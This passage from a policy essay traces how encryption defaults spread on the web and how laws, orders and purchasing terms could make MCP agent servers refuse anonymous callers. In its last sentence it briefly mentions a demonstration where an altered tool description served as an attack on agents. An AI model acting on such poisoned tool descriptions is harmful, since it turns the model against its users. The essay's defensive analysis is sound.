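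Four months later the IETF published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). It recorded a consensus from discussions since the previous November that mass surveillance is an attack on privacy, and that protocol designers should make it much more expensive or impossible where they can. Designers must be able to justify their decisions about this if asked. The RFC does not require encryption in every protocol, and it acknowledges that the IETF does not control the implementation or deployment of its standards.

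The working group kept its decision not to require TLS after RFC 7258 appeared. Nottingham's *Shepherd writeup*, a summary for the IETF's final review, reports that opponents of a requirement objected to the cost and administration of certificates and to the changes that sites would have to make to their pages. Most of the justification rested on a sentence in the group's charter, written before the Snowden disclosures and RFC 7258, that told it to serve "common existing deployments" of HTTP. Nottingham described the consensus as "somewhat uneasy (but also pragmatic)".

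### How two browsers set the default

The developers of Firefox and Chrome set the default for the web. They said throughout the debate that their browsers would use HTTP/2 only over TLS, and then released them with no unencrypted mode for it. Microsoft's plans were less clear. A participant to whom Nottingham (2014) replied in October pointed out that Microsoft had repeatedly said it would support HTTP/2 without encryption. But the first test version of its browser with HTTP/2 also required TLS.

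By March 2015 no publicly released browser could use HTTP/2 unencrypted, according to *TLS in HTTP/2* (2015), a blog post by a participant in the group. The post calls TLS "mandatory in effect". A company could still run HTTP/2 unencrypted between its own machines, and some software supported this, but a public website that did so would have had no visitors using HTTP/2.

HTTP/2 treats encryption much as MCP treats authorization. It is optional, but anyone who uses it must meet strict conditions, which for HTTP/2 include using TLS 1.2 or later. Encryption still became the default on the web because the most important clients refused to use HTTP/2 without it, whereas MCP clients mostly accept connections without authorization.

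The refusal also did the browsers little harm. A site without a certificate stayed on HTTP/1.1 and lost the extra speed but no visitors. Firefox and Chrome therefore had no broken sites to explain to their users, whereas a ban on plain HTTP in 2015 would have broken more than half of all page loads.

Schools, prisons, antivirus companies and network operators objected because they wanted to inspect or store traffic, and makers of small devices such as printers did not want to manage certificates. One reader of the blog post complained more generally that the people who decide what browsers implement hold an "extremely powerful, yet unacknowledged" position. That description is fair, since the IETF had at least debated the question in public for months, but the decision that counted belonged to a few software teams. Nottingham defended the arrangement, arguing that a standard should leave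 room for users, sites and networks to push against each other, and that requiring encryption in the text would encourage holdouts to stay on the old version or subvert the new one.

A compromise called opportunistic encryption fared worse. It would have encrypted ordinary `http://` connections without the full guarantees of HTTPS, much as STARTTLS does for email. Chan feared that operators would settle for it and never adopt HTTPS. When asked for data in Zurich, Chan admitted to having none and said there was none for the claimed benefits either. The group published the method as an experiment in *Opportunistic Security for HTTP/2* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2017), which the IETF now classes as "Historic".

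### Free certificates, new features and labels

HTTP/2 gave sites a reason to adopt HTTPS, and other changes made it cheaper to adopt or more awkward to refuse.

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, lowered the cost of HTTPS by issuing free certificates automatically. A site's operator installs a program that requests a certificate and proves control of the domain, for instance by placing a file with a random value on the site. The program can then renew the certificate automatically. Felt and colleagues report that more than 20 million of these certificates were active by January 2017. Publishing platforms such as Squarespace also added HTTPS, so the operators of many small sites didn't have to set it up themselves.

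Browser makers limited some new features to secure pages, including service workers, which are scripts that can keep a site working offline. Google's search engine also began to count HTTPS in a site's favor, though only as "a very lightweight signal". In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome started warning people about to type a password or card number into an HTTP page, and Chrome later labelled every HTTP page "Not secure".

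These changes overlapped and reached nearly the whole web, so researchers had no unaffected group of sites for comparison. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and the publishing platforms. For the most popular sites, they credit public demand and the desire to use features that require HTTPS. Most of the team worked at Google or Mozilla and knew the subject well, but these are untested judgments.

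Felt and colleagues found that among 100 popular sites not owned by Google, the number using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 in the year to February 2017. The password warnings began only at the end of that period, so they can explain little of the rise unless site operators acted on advance notice. Free certificates and browser rules can't be the whole explanation either, because they were the same everywhere, while HTTPS use varied by country. In Chrome on Windows, 63% of page loads in the United States used HTTPS, compared with 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

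US federal websites are the closest thing to a comparison group. A White House order moved them to HTTPS ahead of private sites, according to 18F's *Tracking the US government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017).

The "Not secure" labels probably did little to persuade the last holdouts. Thompson and colleagues write that progress largely stopped after about 2020, even though the labels still appeared in the address bar. When Google contacted the companies responsible for the most remaining HTTP traffic, it found that switching was often not especially hard and that nobody had paid attention to it. Many of their sites used HTTP only to redirect visitors to an HTTPS page, so the label never had time to appear.

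### Chrome asks before it connects

Google announced in October 2025 that Chrome would start asking users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, and it shipped the change on schedule. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chrome first turned the prompt on for the more than one billion people using its Enhanced Protection mode, and had turned it on by default for everyone by October 21, 2026. The main reason it gives for replacing the earlier label is that the label appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data.

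Chrome's developers tried to keep the prompt rare. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* that it appears on a user's first visit to an HTTP site, and again only if the user hasn't visited the site for at least two weeks. Users can click through the prompt or turn it off. In early data from the rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no prompt in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more.

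By default, Chrome exempts private addresses, such as `192.168.0.1` or a company's `intranet/`. Many networks use the same private names, so no certification authority can establish who owns one. An attacker would also have to be on the same local network to interfere.

### How TLS 1.3 removed a weak option

A prompt leaves the weak option available, but designers can also remove that option from the next version of a protocol, as the IETF did in TLS 1.3.

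TLS 1.2 lets a browser and server agree on keys in several ways. With RSA key exchange, the browser generates a secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it. Someone who records the traffic and steals the server's private key years later can recover the secret and read everything. With ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, each side generates a temporary private number, sends a value derived from it and computes the same secret from what it receives. Both sides then discard the numbers. The server's long-term key only signs the exchange, so someone who steals it cannot decrypt old recordings. This property, called forward secrecy, was optional in TLS 1.2. TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange and other old methods that lacked it.

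Some large companies relied on the weakness. A bank could copy the encrypted traffic in its data center to a monitoring device that held the servers' private keys and could decrypt all of it. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of an association that represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, asked the TLS working group to delay the standard. He said the companies used this decryption to catch fraud and malware and to trace faults, and that the law required them to keep readable records of what certain employees, such as brokers, wrote.

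Kennedy also rejected the alternatives. Installing a monitoring program on every machine would be far more complex than running one device on the network, and a supervised employee could tamper with the program. Exporting each connection's temporary keys would not scale on busy servers. Intercepting and re-encrypting the traffic would slow it down and add points of failure.

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) answered the request with "no" and explained, "We're trying to build a more secure internet." He added that the group had reached its fifteenth draft and dropped RSA about a dozen drafts earlier.

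Other participants then proposed a way around the change. A server would reuse a number meant to be temporary for every connection and give a copy to the monitoring devices. The EFF, a digital rights group, campaigned against the idea. It objected that public websites might adopt it too, by accident or on purpose, and expose their users. It also argued that a company in control of its servers could record the data there instead. The second point seems right for most of the uses Kennedy listed, because the old method already needed the server's private key. Kennedy's complaint about the cost of replacing the equipment was still reasonable.

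### The ETSI variant and what became of it

The IETF declined to standardize the proposal, so BITS took it to ETSI, a European standards body. In October 2018, two months after the IETF published TLS 1.3, ETSI published the reused-key method as "enterprise TLS", or eTLS. In a press release, ETSI (2018) described it as "created by industry, for industry".

The IETF had no power to stop this, but it could object to the name. In December its security directors complained that "eTLS" would mislead people about what the protocol protected (IETF 2018). ETSI kept the reused key and defended the needs of companies that must meet audit requirements (ETSI 2019). But it renamed the protocol Enterprise Transport Security, and gave way on a smaller complaint about the web addresses the protocol used. A month later the protocol appeared in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191*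 (2019) rates its lack of forward secrecy as medium severity, 5.9 out of 10.

In its letter, the IETF acknowledged that ordinary TLS 1.3 clients can connect to a server that uses the variant. So even a browser that requires TLS 1.3 cannot detect from a single connection that the server's operator has given others the means to decrypt it. Agent clients have the same problem with servers that advertise a login but handle it badly.

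The companies eventually got help with monitoring. *Now Available*, from the US standards institute NIST, announces a final guide to inspecting TLS 1.3 traffic inside a company's own data center. According to the catalogue entry for Newhouse (2025), *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, the guide's subjects include keys with a limited lifetime and "break and inspect", the interception that Kennedy had disliked. The public standard stayed strict, and companies that wanted an exception had to build it on their own networks. Staying on TLS 1.2 is also becoming a less reliable way to avoid the change, since a 2025 list of the group's drafts, *Transport Layer Security (tls) Internet Drafts*, includes one that deprecates RSA key exchange in that version too.

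QUIC, which the IETF standardized in 2021, leaves even less choice because it has TLS 1.3 built in and no unencrypted mode that an operator could select or an attacker could force. It carries HTTP/3, the current version of the web's protocol. Sites that want plain HTTP can still use an older version, so the encryption requirement applies only to sites that move to HTTP/3.

Browser makers can also withdraw options already in use, and much faster than MCP's maintainers, whose deprecation policy normally allows at least a year. On December 3, 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from March 15, 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities' keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256. The change is part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Sites whose certificates depend on such a key have just over three months to replace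 them, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

### What agent clients could copy

HTTPS spread once certificates were free and a few browsers had begun to withhold features from sites without them. In the cost model, *C* fell close to zero while *gV* rose. For MCP logins, the closest equivalent to Let's Encrypt would be an SDK that generates tokens automatically, as MCP Inspector already does.

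Google made the prompt a default only after HTTPS had reached roughly 97% or more of page loads on public sites. If an MCP client showed a similar prompt today for every server without a login, users would see it for roughly half of the servers that outsiders can find, and they would soon learn to click "allow" without reading. The HTTP/2 method suits this stage better. A client maker could offer a new feature, such as the charts and forms of MCP Apps, only to servers that require a credential or whose operators have marked them as public. Existing servers would keep working, and their developers would have a reason to choose one of the two options.

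Chrome's exception for private sites would be a bad model for agent protocols. It makes sense for encryption because an outsider can't easily tamper with traffic on an office network. But the weather server was on such a network, and so were colleagues who should not have seen the employee list.

Encryption was also unusually easy to require, because almost every public site needs the same protection and a browser can check for it before sending any data, without knowing what the site is for. Most safety choices in an agent protocol lack one or both of these advantages.

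| Choice | Does one answer suit nearly every public server? | Can the client check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | Yes | Yes, before it sends a request |
| Login | No, because some data are meant for everyone | Partly, by trying a request without a token |
| Scope of access | No, it depends on the job | Only what the token's scopes are called, not what the server allows |
| Approval of an action | No, it depends on what the user wants | The client controls this itself |

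A hospital's agent might call the same deletion tool, with the same valid token, to clear test entries and later to erase a patient's records. Both requests would arrive over TLS and pass the login check. To stop the second, the client or the server needs to know which records the user meant to delete, and certificates don't contain that information.

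## Laws, purchasing rules and government guidance

Governments can impose fines for unsafe defaults, which browser makers and mailbox providers cannot do. But hardly any government rules apply to the people who write protocols. The binding rules apply mostly to companies that sell products and agencies that run systems, and the government documents that address AI agents are only advisory.

| Rule | Force | Whom it binds | Default it can change |
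|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law, with fines | Makers, importers and distributors of products sold in the EU | Shipped |
| UK and California device laws | Law, with penalties | Makers of connected devices and, in the UK, importers and distributors | Shipped |
| US Binding Operational Directive 18-01 | Compulsory order | Civilian federal agencies | Deployed |
| Purchasing conditions | Contract | Suppliers who want the sale | Shipped and deployed |
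| US Circular A-119 | Policy for agencies | Federal agencies choosing a standard | Specification, weakly |
| NIST's agent initiative and the April 2026 guidance | Advice | Nobody | Any, if people follow it |

Laws mostly can't set a specification's defaults directly, because a specification like MCP is a set of instructions for developers, not a product that people install or connect to. A legislature that wanted MCP to require logins would have to regulate MCP servers, clients and libraries, and hope that the maintainers then changed the specification to match.

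### "Secure by default" in EU law

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU. The maker must assess the product's security risks and, where applicable, supply it with a "secure by default configuration".

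The CRA doesn't define that phrase, but other requirements in the same annex supply some detail. A product must keep out unauthorized users through measures such as authentication and report possible intrusions. It must process only the data it needs, and record relevant activity unless the user opts out. These requirements cover caller identity, scope of access and logging fairly well, but none mentions a person approving an AI model's actions. A maker and a business customer can also agree on a less secure configuration for a tailor-made product.

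National authorities can fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the earlier cost model, adding access control would cost the developer $2,000 more than the developer would gain from it. A possible $200,000 fine would make access control worth adding if the developer thought the chance of being fined was above 1%. Authorities would have to inspect small software products fairly often for developers to believe even that chance.

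A maker might say it left the login off because some customers' clients can't log in. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) gives a closely similar example, in which a product has to exchange data with older systems that support only a less secure protocol. The maker may include that protocol, but if the product can also support a secure one, the Commission expects the maker to turn the secure one on by default and allow the other only where interoperability requires it. The maker must also document the constraint, reduce the risk in other ways and check periodically whether the constraint still exists.

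Under that reading, a company that sells an MCP server for private records could offer anonymous access as an option but not as the default. It couldn't blame the standard for an anonymous default, since MCP doesn't require remote servers to accept anonymous callers.

The Commission published the final guidance in July 2026. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), says the guidance still tells makers to document interoperability constraints and compensate for them. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the authorities that inspect products to use it to interpret the law consistently.

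### Which MCP software the law covers

The answer depends mainly on who supplies the software, whether they make money from it and whose machine it runs on.

| Item | Does the CRA apply? | Must it be secure by default? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server that a company sells for customers to install | Yes, to the seller | Yes |
| Desktop AI application from a commercial maker, even if free of charge | Yes, to the maker | Yes |
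| Hosted MCP server that customers only connect to | Usually not | No |
| Free SDK that nobody monetizes | Lighter rules for the organization that sustains it | No |
| Example code in a tutorial | No, according to the March draft | No |
| Server that a company writes for its own staff | No, because nobody supplies it to a market | No |
| The MCP specification | No | No |

The third row leaves the largest gap. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary of the final guidance, software counts as a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems, but not if it runs elsewhere and they only access it. The exception is remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the product's maker designed it or had it designed. A company that sells a desktop AI application and runs a server the application depends on must therefore secure both.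 But most of the open servers that researchers found on the internet probably belong to people who sell no such product.

Another EU law, the network security directive known as NIS2, covers some hosted services because it applies to cloud providers that are at least medium-sized. A three-person company that hosts an MCP server for paying customers could fall outside both laws, unless it has another role that one of them covers.

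The weather server would also have fallen outside the CRA, because its developers built it for colleagues. In the EU, the company would still have had duties under the General Data Protection Regulation once the server held employee records. That law applies to whoever decides how to use the data, and it requires data protection by default. Employees could also have used their right to complain under it if they had found out what happened.

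### The organizations behind free libraries

EU legislators created a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organizations that sustain free software that companies build into commercial products. In two examples in the Commission's draft, a company publishes a free library, similar to an SDK, without monetizing it, and the Commission treats the company as the library's steward.

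The steward of MCP's official SDKs is probably a Linux Foundation entity. The draft names foundations that host collaborative projects as likely stewards, but it assigns responsibility for free software to whoever controls its releases. MCP gives much of that control to individual maintainers, and an individual cannot be a steward. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook*, a guide from an open-source security group, also notes that not every project needs a steward.

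A steward's main duty is to write a verifiable cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, according to the law's text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*. It must also cooperate with the authorities. Its reporting duties depend on its role. A steward that supplies engineers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but one that only manages a project's brand and events need not report attacks. The European Commission says in its summary of the open-source rules that stewards cannot be fined.

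So the CRA does not oblige anyone to change the SDK's login default, but it could have an indirect effect. A company that builds the SDK into a product must check the component with due care and make the finished product secure by default. It would therefore either add the missing login or press the maintainers to add it. One permissive default in the Python SDK had already been classed as a defect in the public vulnerability record. If a researcher reported the missing login in the same way and the maintainers accepted the report, the steward's vulnerability policy would cover it.

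The Commission may also set up voluntary security attestations for free software, which users, manufacturers and public bodies could pay for. An attestation that an SDK refuses anonymous callers on a network would give manufacturers a reason to prefer that SDK.

### A new tool can make a new product

When the weather server gained the employee tool, nothing prompted anyone to reconsider its login. For products on sale in the EU, the CRA requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The modified product counts as new, and the maker has to assess the affected parts again. Addleshaw Goddard reports that even a security update can qualify if it changes how data flows or adds an interface that outsiders can reach, and the maker did not foresee this in the original risk assessment.

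Suppose a company sells a server with one forecast tool and later adds a tool that lists staff by location. The new tool changes the product's purpose and the harm an intruder could do, so the company would almost certainly have to reassess the product. If the first assessment had vaguely described the product as "a server for location data", the company might argue that it had foreseen the change, so inspectors would need to read these assessments critically.

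Few of these duties apply yet. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. For a vulnerability, they must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). The secure-by-default requirement and the rules on stewards' policies apply from December 11, 2027. Products on the market before that date must meet the secure-by-default requirement only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards.

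Makers also lack most of the technical standards meant to guide them. A harmonized standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming the product complies. No CRA standard had been cited there by late July 2026. The standards bodies published the first one on November 18, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first covers general principles. The Commission's examples of products covered by the wider set include door locks, routers, browsers and password managers, but no agent software.

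### What the password laws did

The UK and California regulate one default, the factory-set password, much more precisely. Many cameras and routers used to ship with the same password, such as "admin". In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about sixty well-known factory logins.

California's law, in force since January 2020, requires makers to give connected devices "reasonable" security. For a device that people can log in to from outside the local network, a maker can meet this requirement by giving each unit a different password or making the user set a new one before first use. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime, in force since April 2024, bans universal default passwords on consumer devices. Each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user, and makers cannot number them in sequence. The maximum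 penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Neither law would apply to an MCP server distributed as separate software for an ordinary computer. California's law expressly excludes third-party software that a user adds to a device. Still, both laws show that legislators can describe a safe default in a sentence without choosing a login technology. MCP Inspector's developers already meet the same standard voluntarily by using random tokens.

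The UK wording also has a weakness in that it governs only the passwords a device has, so a device with no password seems to comply with that rule. MCP has the same weakness, because its authorization requirements apply only "when supported". California's broader duty of reasonable security in principle covers devices without passwords, but leaves a court to decide what is reasonable.

There is little good evidence of either law's effect. Makers tend to sell one design in many countries, so a law in one place can improve devices elsewhere, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Old devices with shared passwords also remain in use for years. The laws suggest that writing a required default is practical, but they are weaker evidence that it reduces attacks.

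### An order to federal agencies

Better evidence comes from a US government order covering its own systems. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which required civilian agencies to secure their email and websites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, publishes the text as *BOD 18-01*. The directive exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems.

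DHS set a sequence of deadlines, and a similar order for agent protocols could follow the same sequence. The last column of this table is a sketch that no agency has proposed.

| Deadline | Directive 18-01 | A possible order for agent servers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Send DHS a plan | List every MCP and A2A server, including those that contractors run, and name an owner for each |
| 90 days | Offer encryption between mail servers, and publish SPF and DMARC records, with "none" accepted | Record anonymous calls and find out who depends on them |
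| 120 days | Serve public websites only over HTTPS, and switch off outdated encryption | Require a credential on every server that a named official has not approved as public |
| One year | Set DMARC to "reject" | Configure the agency's clients to refuse all other open servers |

The directive allowed "none" only as a temporary step toward "reject", while the mailbox providers accepted it indefinitely. Agencies had nine months between the two deadlines to find forgotten senders. Operators of agent servers would need the same interval, because some anonymous callers will be legitimate programs that nobody documented.

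DMARC adoption at the agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap*, but the wider internet was still far behind in 2026. In October 2018, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *DHS must hold agencies accountable for failure to comply*, complained that many agencies had missed the final deadline. For HTTPS, the directive extended the earlier White House order, but CISA gives no before-and-after figures.

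The 2017 directive worked partly because DHS could check compliance from outside. DHS scanned agencies' systems, and agencies had to report their progress every 30 days. DHS had also used scan data to choose the web requirements, which would fix seven of the ten most common vulnerabilities its scans had found. An outside scan could find an agency's open MCP servers on the internet just as easily, but it would miss internal ones like the weather server. The directive covered only internet-facing systems, so an order for agent protocols would also have to make agencies scan their own networks.

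Such an order could also influence suppliers. The directive covered systems that contractors ran for an agency. CISA encouraged agencies to ask their vendors for a missing HTTPS feature and said some had succeeded. It has since turned the directive into voluntary advice for everyone else, titled *Enhanced Email and Web Security*.

### Buying on stricter terms

A purchaser can act without waiting for a legislature. The hospital engineer who wanted to change MCP would have to wait until at least September 2027 for a new revision, but the hospital could write the same rule into its next tender. In the cost model, the developer would change its decision if it faced losing one customer worth more than $2,000.

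Under EU law, a member state can't set stricter cybersecurity conditions for selling a product that already complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, but public and private bodies can set stricter requirements for the products they buy. Governments must also consider security when they procure products covered by the act. Germany, for instance, could not ban a compliant MCP server on the ground that its login was too weak, but German hospitals could refuse to buy it.

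Circular A-119, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget and revised in 2016, directs US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The body that develops such a standard should be open and balanced, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by consensus.

MCP meets only some of these conditions. Its discussions are open, but Anthropic's share of the Core Maintainers counts against balance, and the Lead Maintainers' veto, which nobody can appeal, counts against consensus. A2A has no veto, but its committee is hardly balanced either, since every seat belongs to a company. OAuth, an IETF standard, fits the policy much better than either agent protocol because the IETF has an appeals procedure and reserves no seats for companies.

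This would not prevent an agency from using MCP, because the circular allows other widely used standards where no suitable consensus standard exists. But if the maintainers want agencies to be able to cite MCP without explaining the choice, they have a modest incentive to add an appeals procedure and limit one company's share of the votes.

The circular also would not prevent CISA from requiring a login for agent servers. DHS required DMARC more than eight years before the IETF published it as a standards-track document. CISA's order could specify OAuth or another established login method without setting rules for the rest of MCP.

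### Government advice on agents

US policy on agents themselves currently relies on persuasion. In February 2026, the standards institute NIST launched a program to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encourage community-led open-source protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*).

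NIST began with consultations. It asked for information on agent security by March 9, took comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization until April 2, and planned listening sessions, starting in April, about barriers to adoption in particular sectors. It also promised research and guidelines. None of this binds MCP's maintainers. The program could still help the hospital engineer, who needs evidence of how many systems a stricter default would break. NIST could collect that evidence from many companies without naming them.

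In April 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The NSA (2026), one of the signatories, lists five kinds of risk: excessive privileges, insecure design and configuration, agent misbehavior, the complexity of connected systems, and unclear accountability. The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, with monitoring and human oversight. This advice is broader than the CRA, whose annex covers security but does not require a person to approve an agent's actions.

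The guidance only "encourages" organizations to adopt its measures. It is written for organizations that use agents, and they have to correct permissive defaults one installation at a time. An SDK author could correct the same default for thousands of installations with one change. The advice would have more force if a buyer copied it into a contract, or if a court used it to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care.

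### Objections to binding rules

Agent protocols change quickly, so a law can preserve a mistake, as would have happened if a legislature had made Dynamic Client Registration compulsory in 2025. DHS had a similar problem on a smaller scale when it directed agencies to disable 3DES, a weak encryption method, on their mail servers. Eleven months later, it had to grant a temporary exception because disabling 3DES proved too difficult.

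Europe's AI Act, a separate law, gives critics another example. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the act that were presented as simplification. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave Brussels more time.

These are good reasons not to name a mechanism in a law, but they are much weaker reasons not to require a result, such as "refuse unknown callers unless someone has chosen otherwise". The CRA takes this second approach and calls its requirements "technology-neutral". This leaves a small company to work out for itself what "secure by default" means for an MCP server, at least until a relevant standard exists.

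A company can also satisfy a rule on paper without making anyone safer. Small Wars Journal's *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace* criticized the DMARC order for not solving phishing, since attackers routinely get around the protection. That is true, but DMARC was designed to stop domain forgery, and an order can't achieve more than the technology it requires. A login rule for MCP would be limited in the same way. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt said of NIST's program, in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" without continuous testing. A rule that inspectors can test with one unauthenticated request is harder to satisfy only on paper than one that requires a policy document.

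Early critics of the CRA mainly complained about the burden on volunteers. Open-source groups warned of a "chilling effect", according to an online encyclopedia's article, *Cyber Resilience Act*. Legislators largely met this objection. Someone who publishes a free tool without monetizing it has no duties, nor do contributors who don't control a project, and stewards face no fines. Small commercial developers got less relief. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes the developer Ron Elemans, who calls the 2027 requirements "extremely heavy" and writes that the five-year period for free security updates restarts with every purchase. Elemans seems to be mistaken about the restart, because the Commission treats all copies of one software version as entering the market on the same day. Five years of updates is still a serious commitment for one person selling an MCP server for a few dollars.

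Rules of this kind also favor large companies, which already have lawyers and login systems. The CRA requires authorities to consider a company's size when they set a fine, but it exempts the smallest companies only from fines for missing the first 24-hour reporting deadline. It also treats installed and hosted software differently, so a developer can avoid the secure-by-default requirement by hosting a server instead of selling it. Hosted servers are usually the ones that strangers can reach. To protect people from open MCP servers, the EU would have to extend some version of the requirement to small hosts. This would not give large companies much advantage if a developer could comply with one line of code.

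### Four ways to write a mandate

The details of a mandate matter more than whether it appears in a law, an order or a contract. Each of the four main options would have had a different result for the weather server.

| Mandate | What the developer must do | What happens on the weather server |
|---|---|---|
| Required feature | Build in a login | The login exists, but nobody turns it on |
| Required default | Keep strangers out until someone decides otherwise | The server stays closed, or someone marks it as public for the forecasts |
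| Duty to justify | Write down why a login is unnecessary, and keep the reasons up to date | The employee tool makes the written reasons false, if anyone rereads them |
| Liability for harm | Pay for the damage | Nothing, unless the employees discover the leak and can prove a loss |

A rule that requires software to offer a safety feature is the easiest kind to test and the least useful here. The IETF's policy, RFC 3365, is a rule of this kind, as was the DHS requirement that mail servers offer encryption. Such rules help mainly when the developer and operator are different people and the operator is careful.

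A duty to justify departures from a default suits choices with no single right answer, such as how much access an agent should have. The CRA's risk assessment works this way. Someone has to think about the question and leave a record for an inspector. But reasons are easy to write, and developers are already expected to do much the same when they depart from a SHOULD in an RFC, with little visible effect on open servers.

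Liability requires no technical rules, and it raises *s*, the developer's share of the harm in the cost model. From December 9, 2026, a revised EU directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost personal data files, but not a breach of privacy alone. It exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity, and according to the Commission's draft on the CRA, source code by itself is not a product under the directive. The employees on the weather server would get no compensation under it. Liability works much better for card payments, because a customer sees the wrong charge on a statement and has an established way to dispute it.

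For caller identity, a required default is the best of the four, provided that it includes a short duty to justify. A buyer could put it in a contract in three sentences:

*A server that accepts requests over a network must refuse callers without a valid credential. The operator may exempt a server if a named person records that anyone may use every tool on it. The exemption ends when a tool is added or changed.*

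The last sentence would have closed the weather server on the day the employee tool appeared. It would also annoy operators who change the tools on their public servers every week, and they would soon write a script to renew the exemption. A buyer could reduce the annoyance by keeping the exemption in place when a change only corrects a tool's description, though the WhatsApp demonstration showed that a changed description can itself be the attack.
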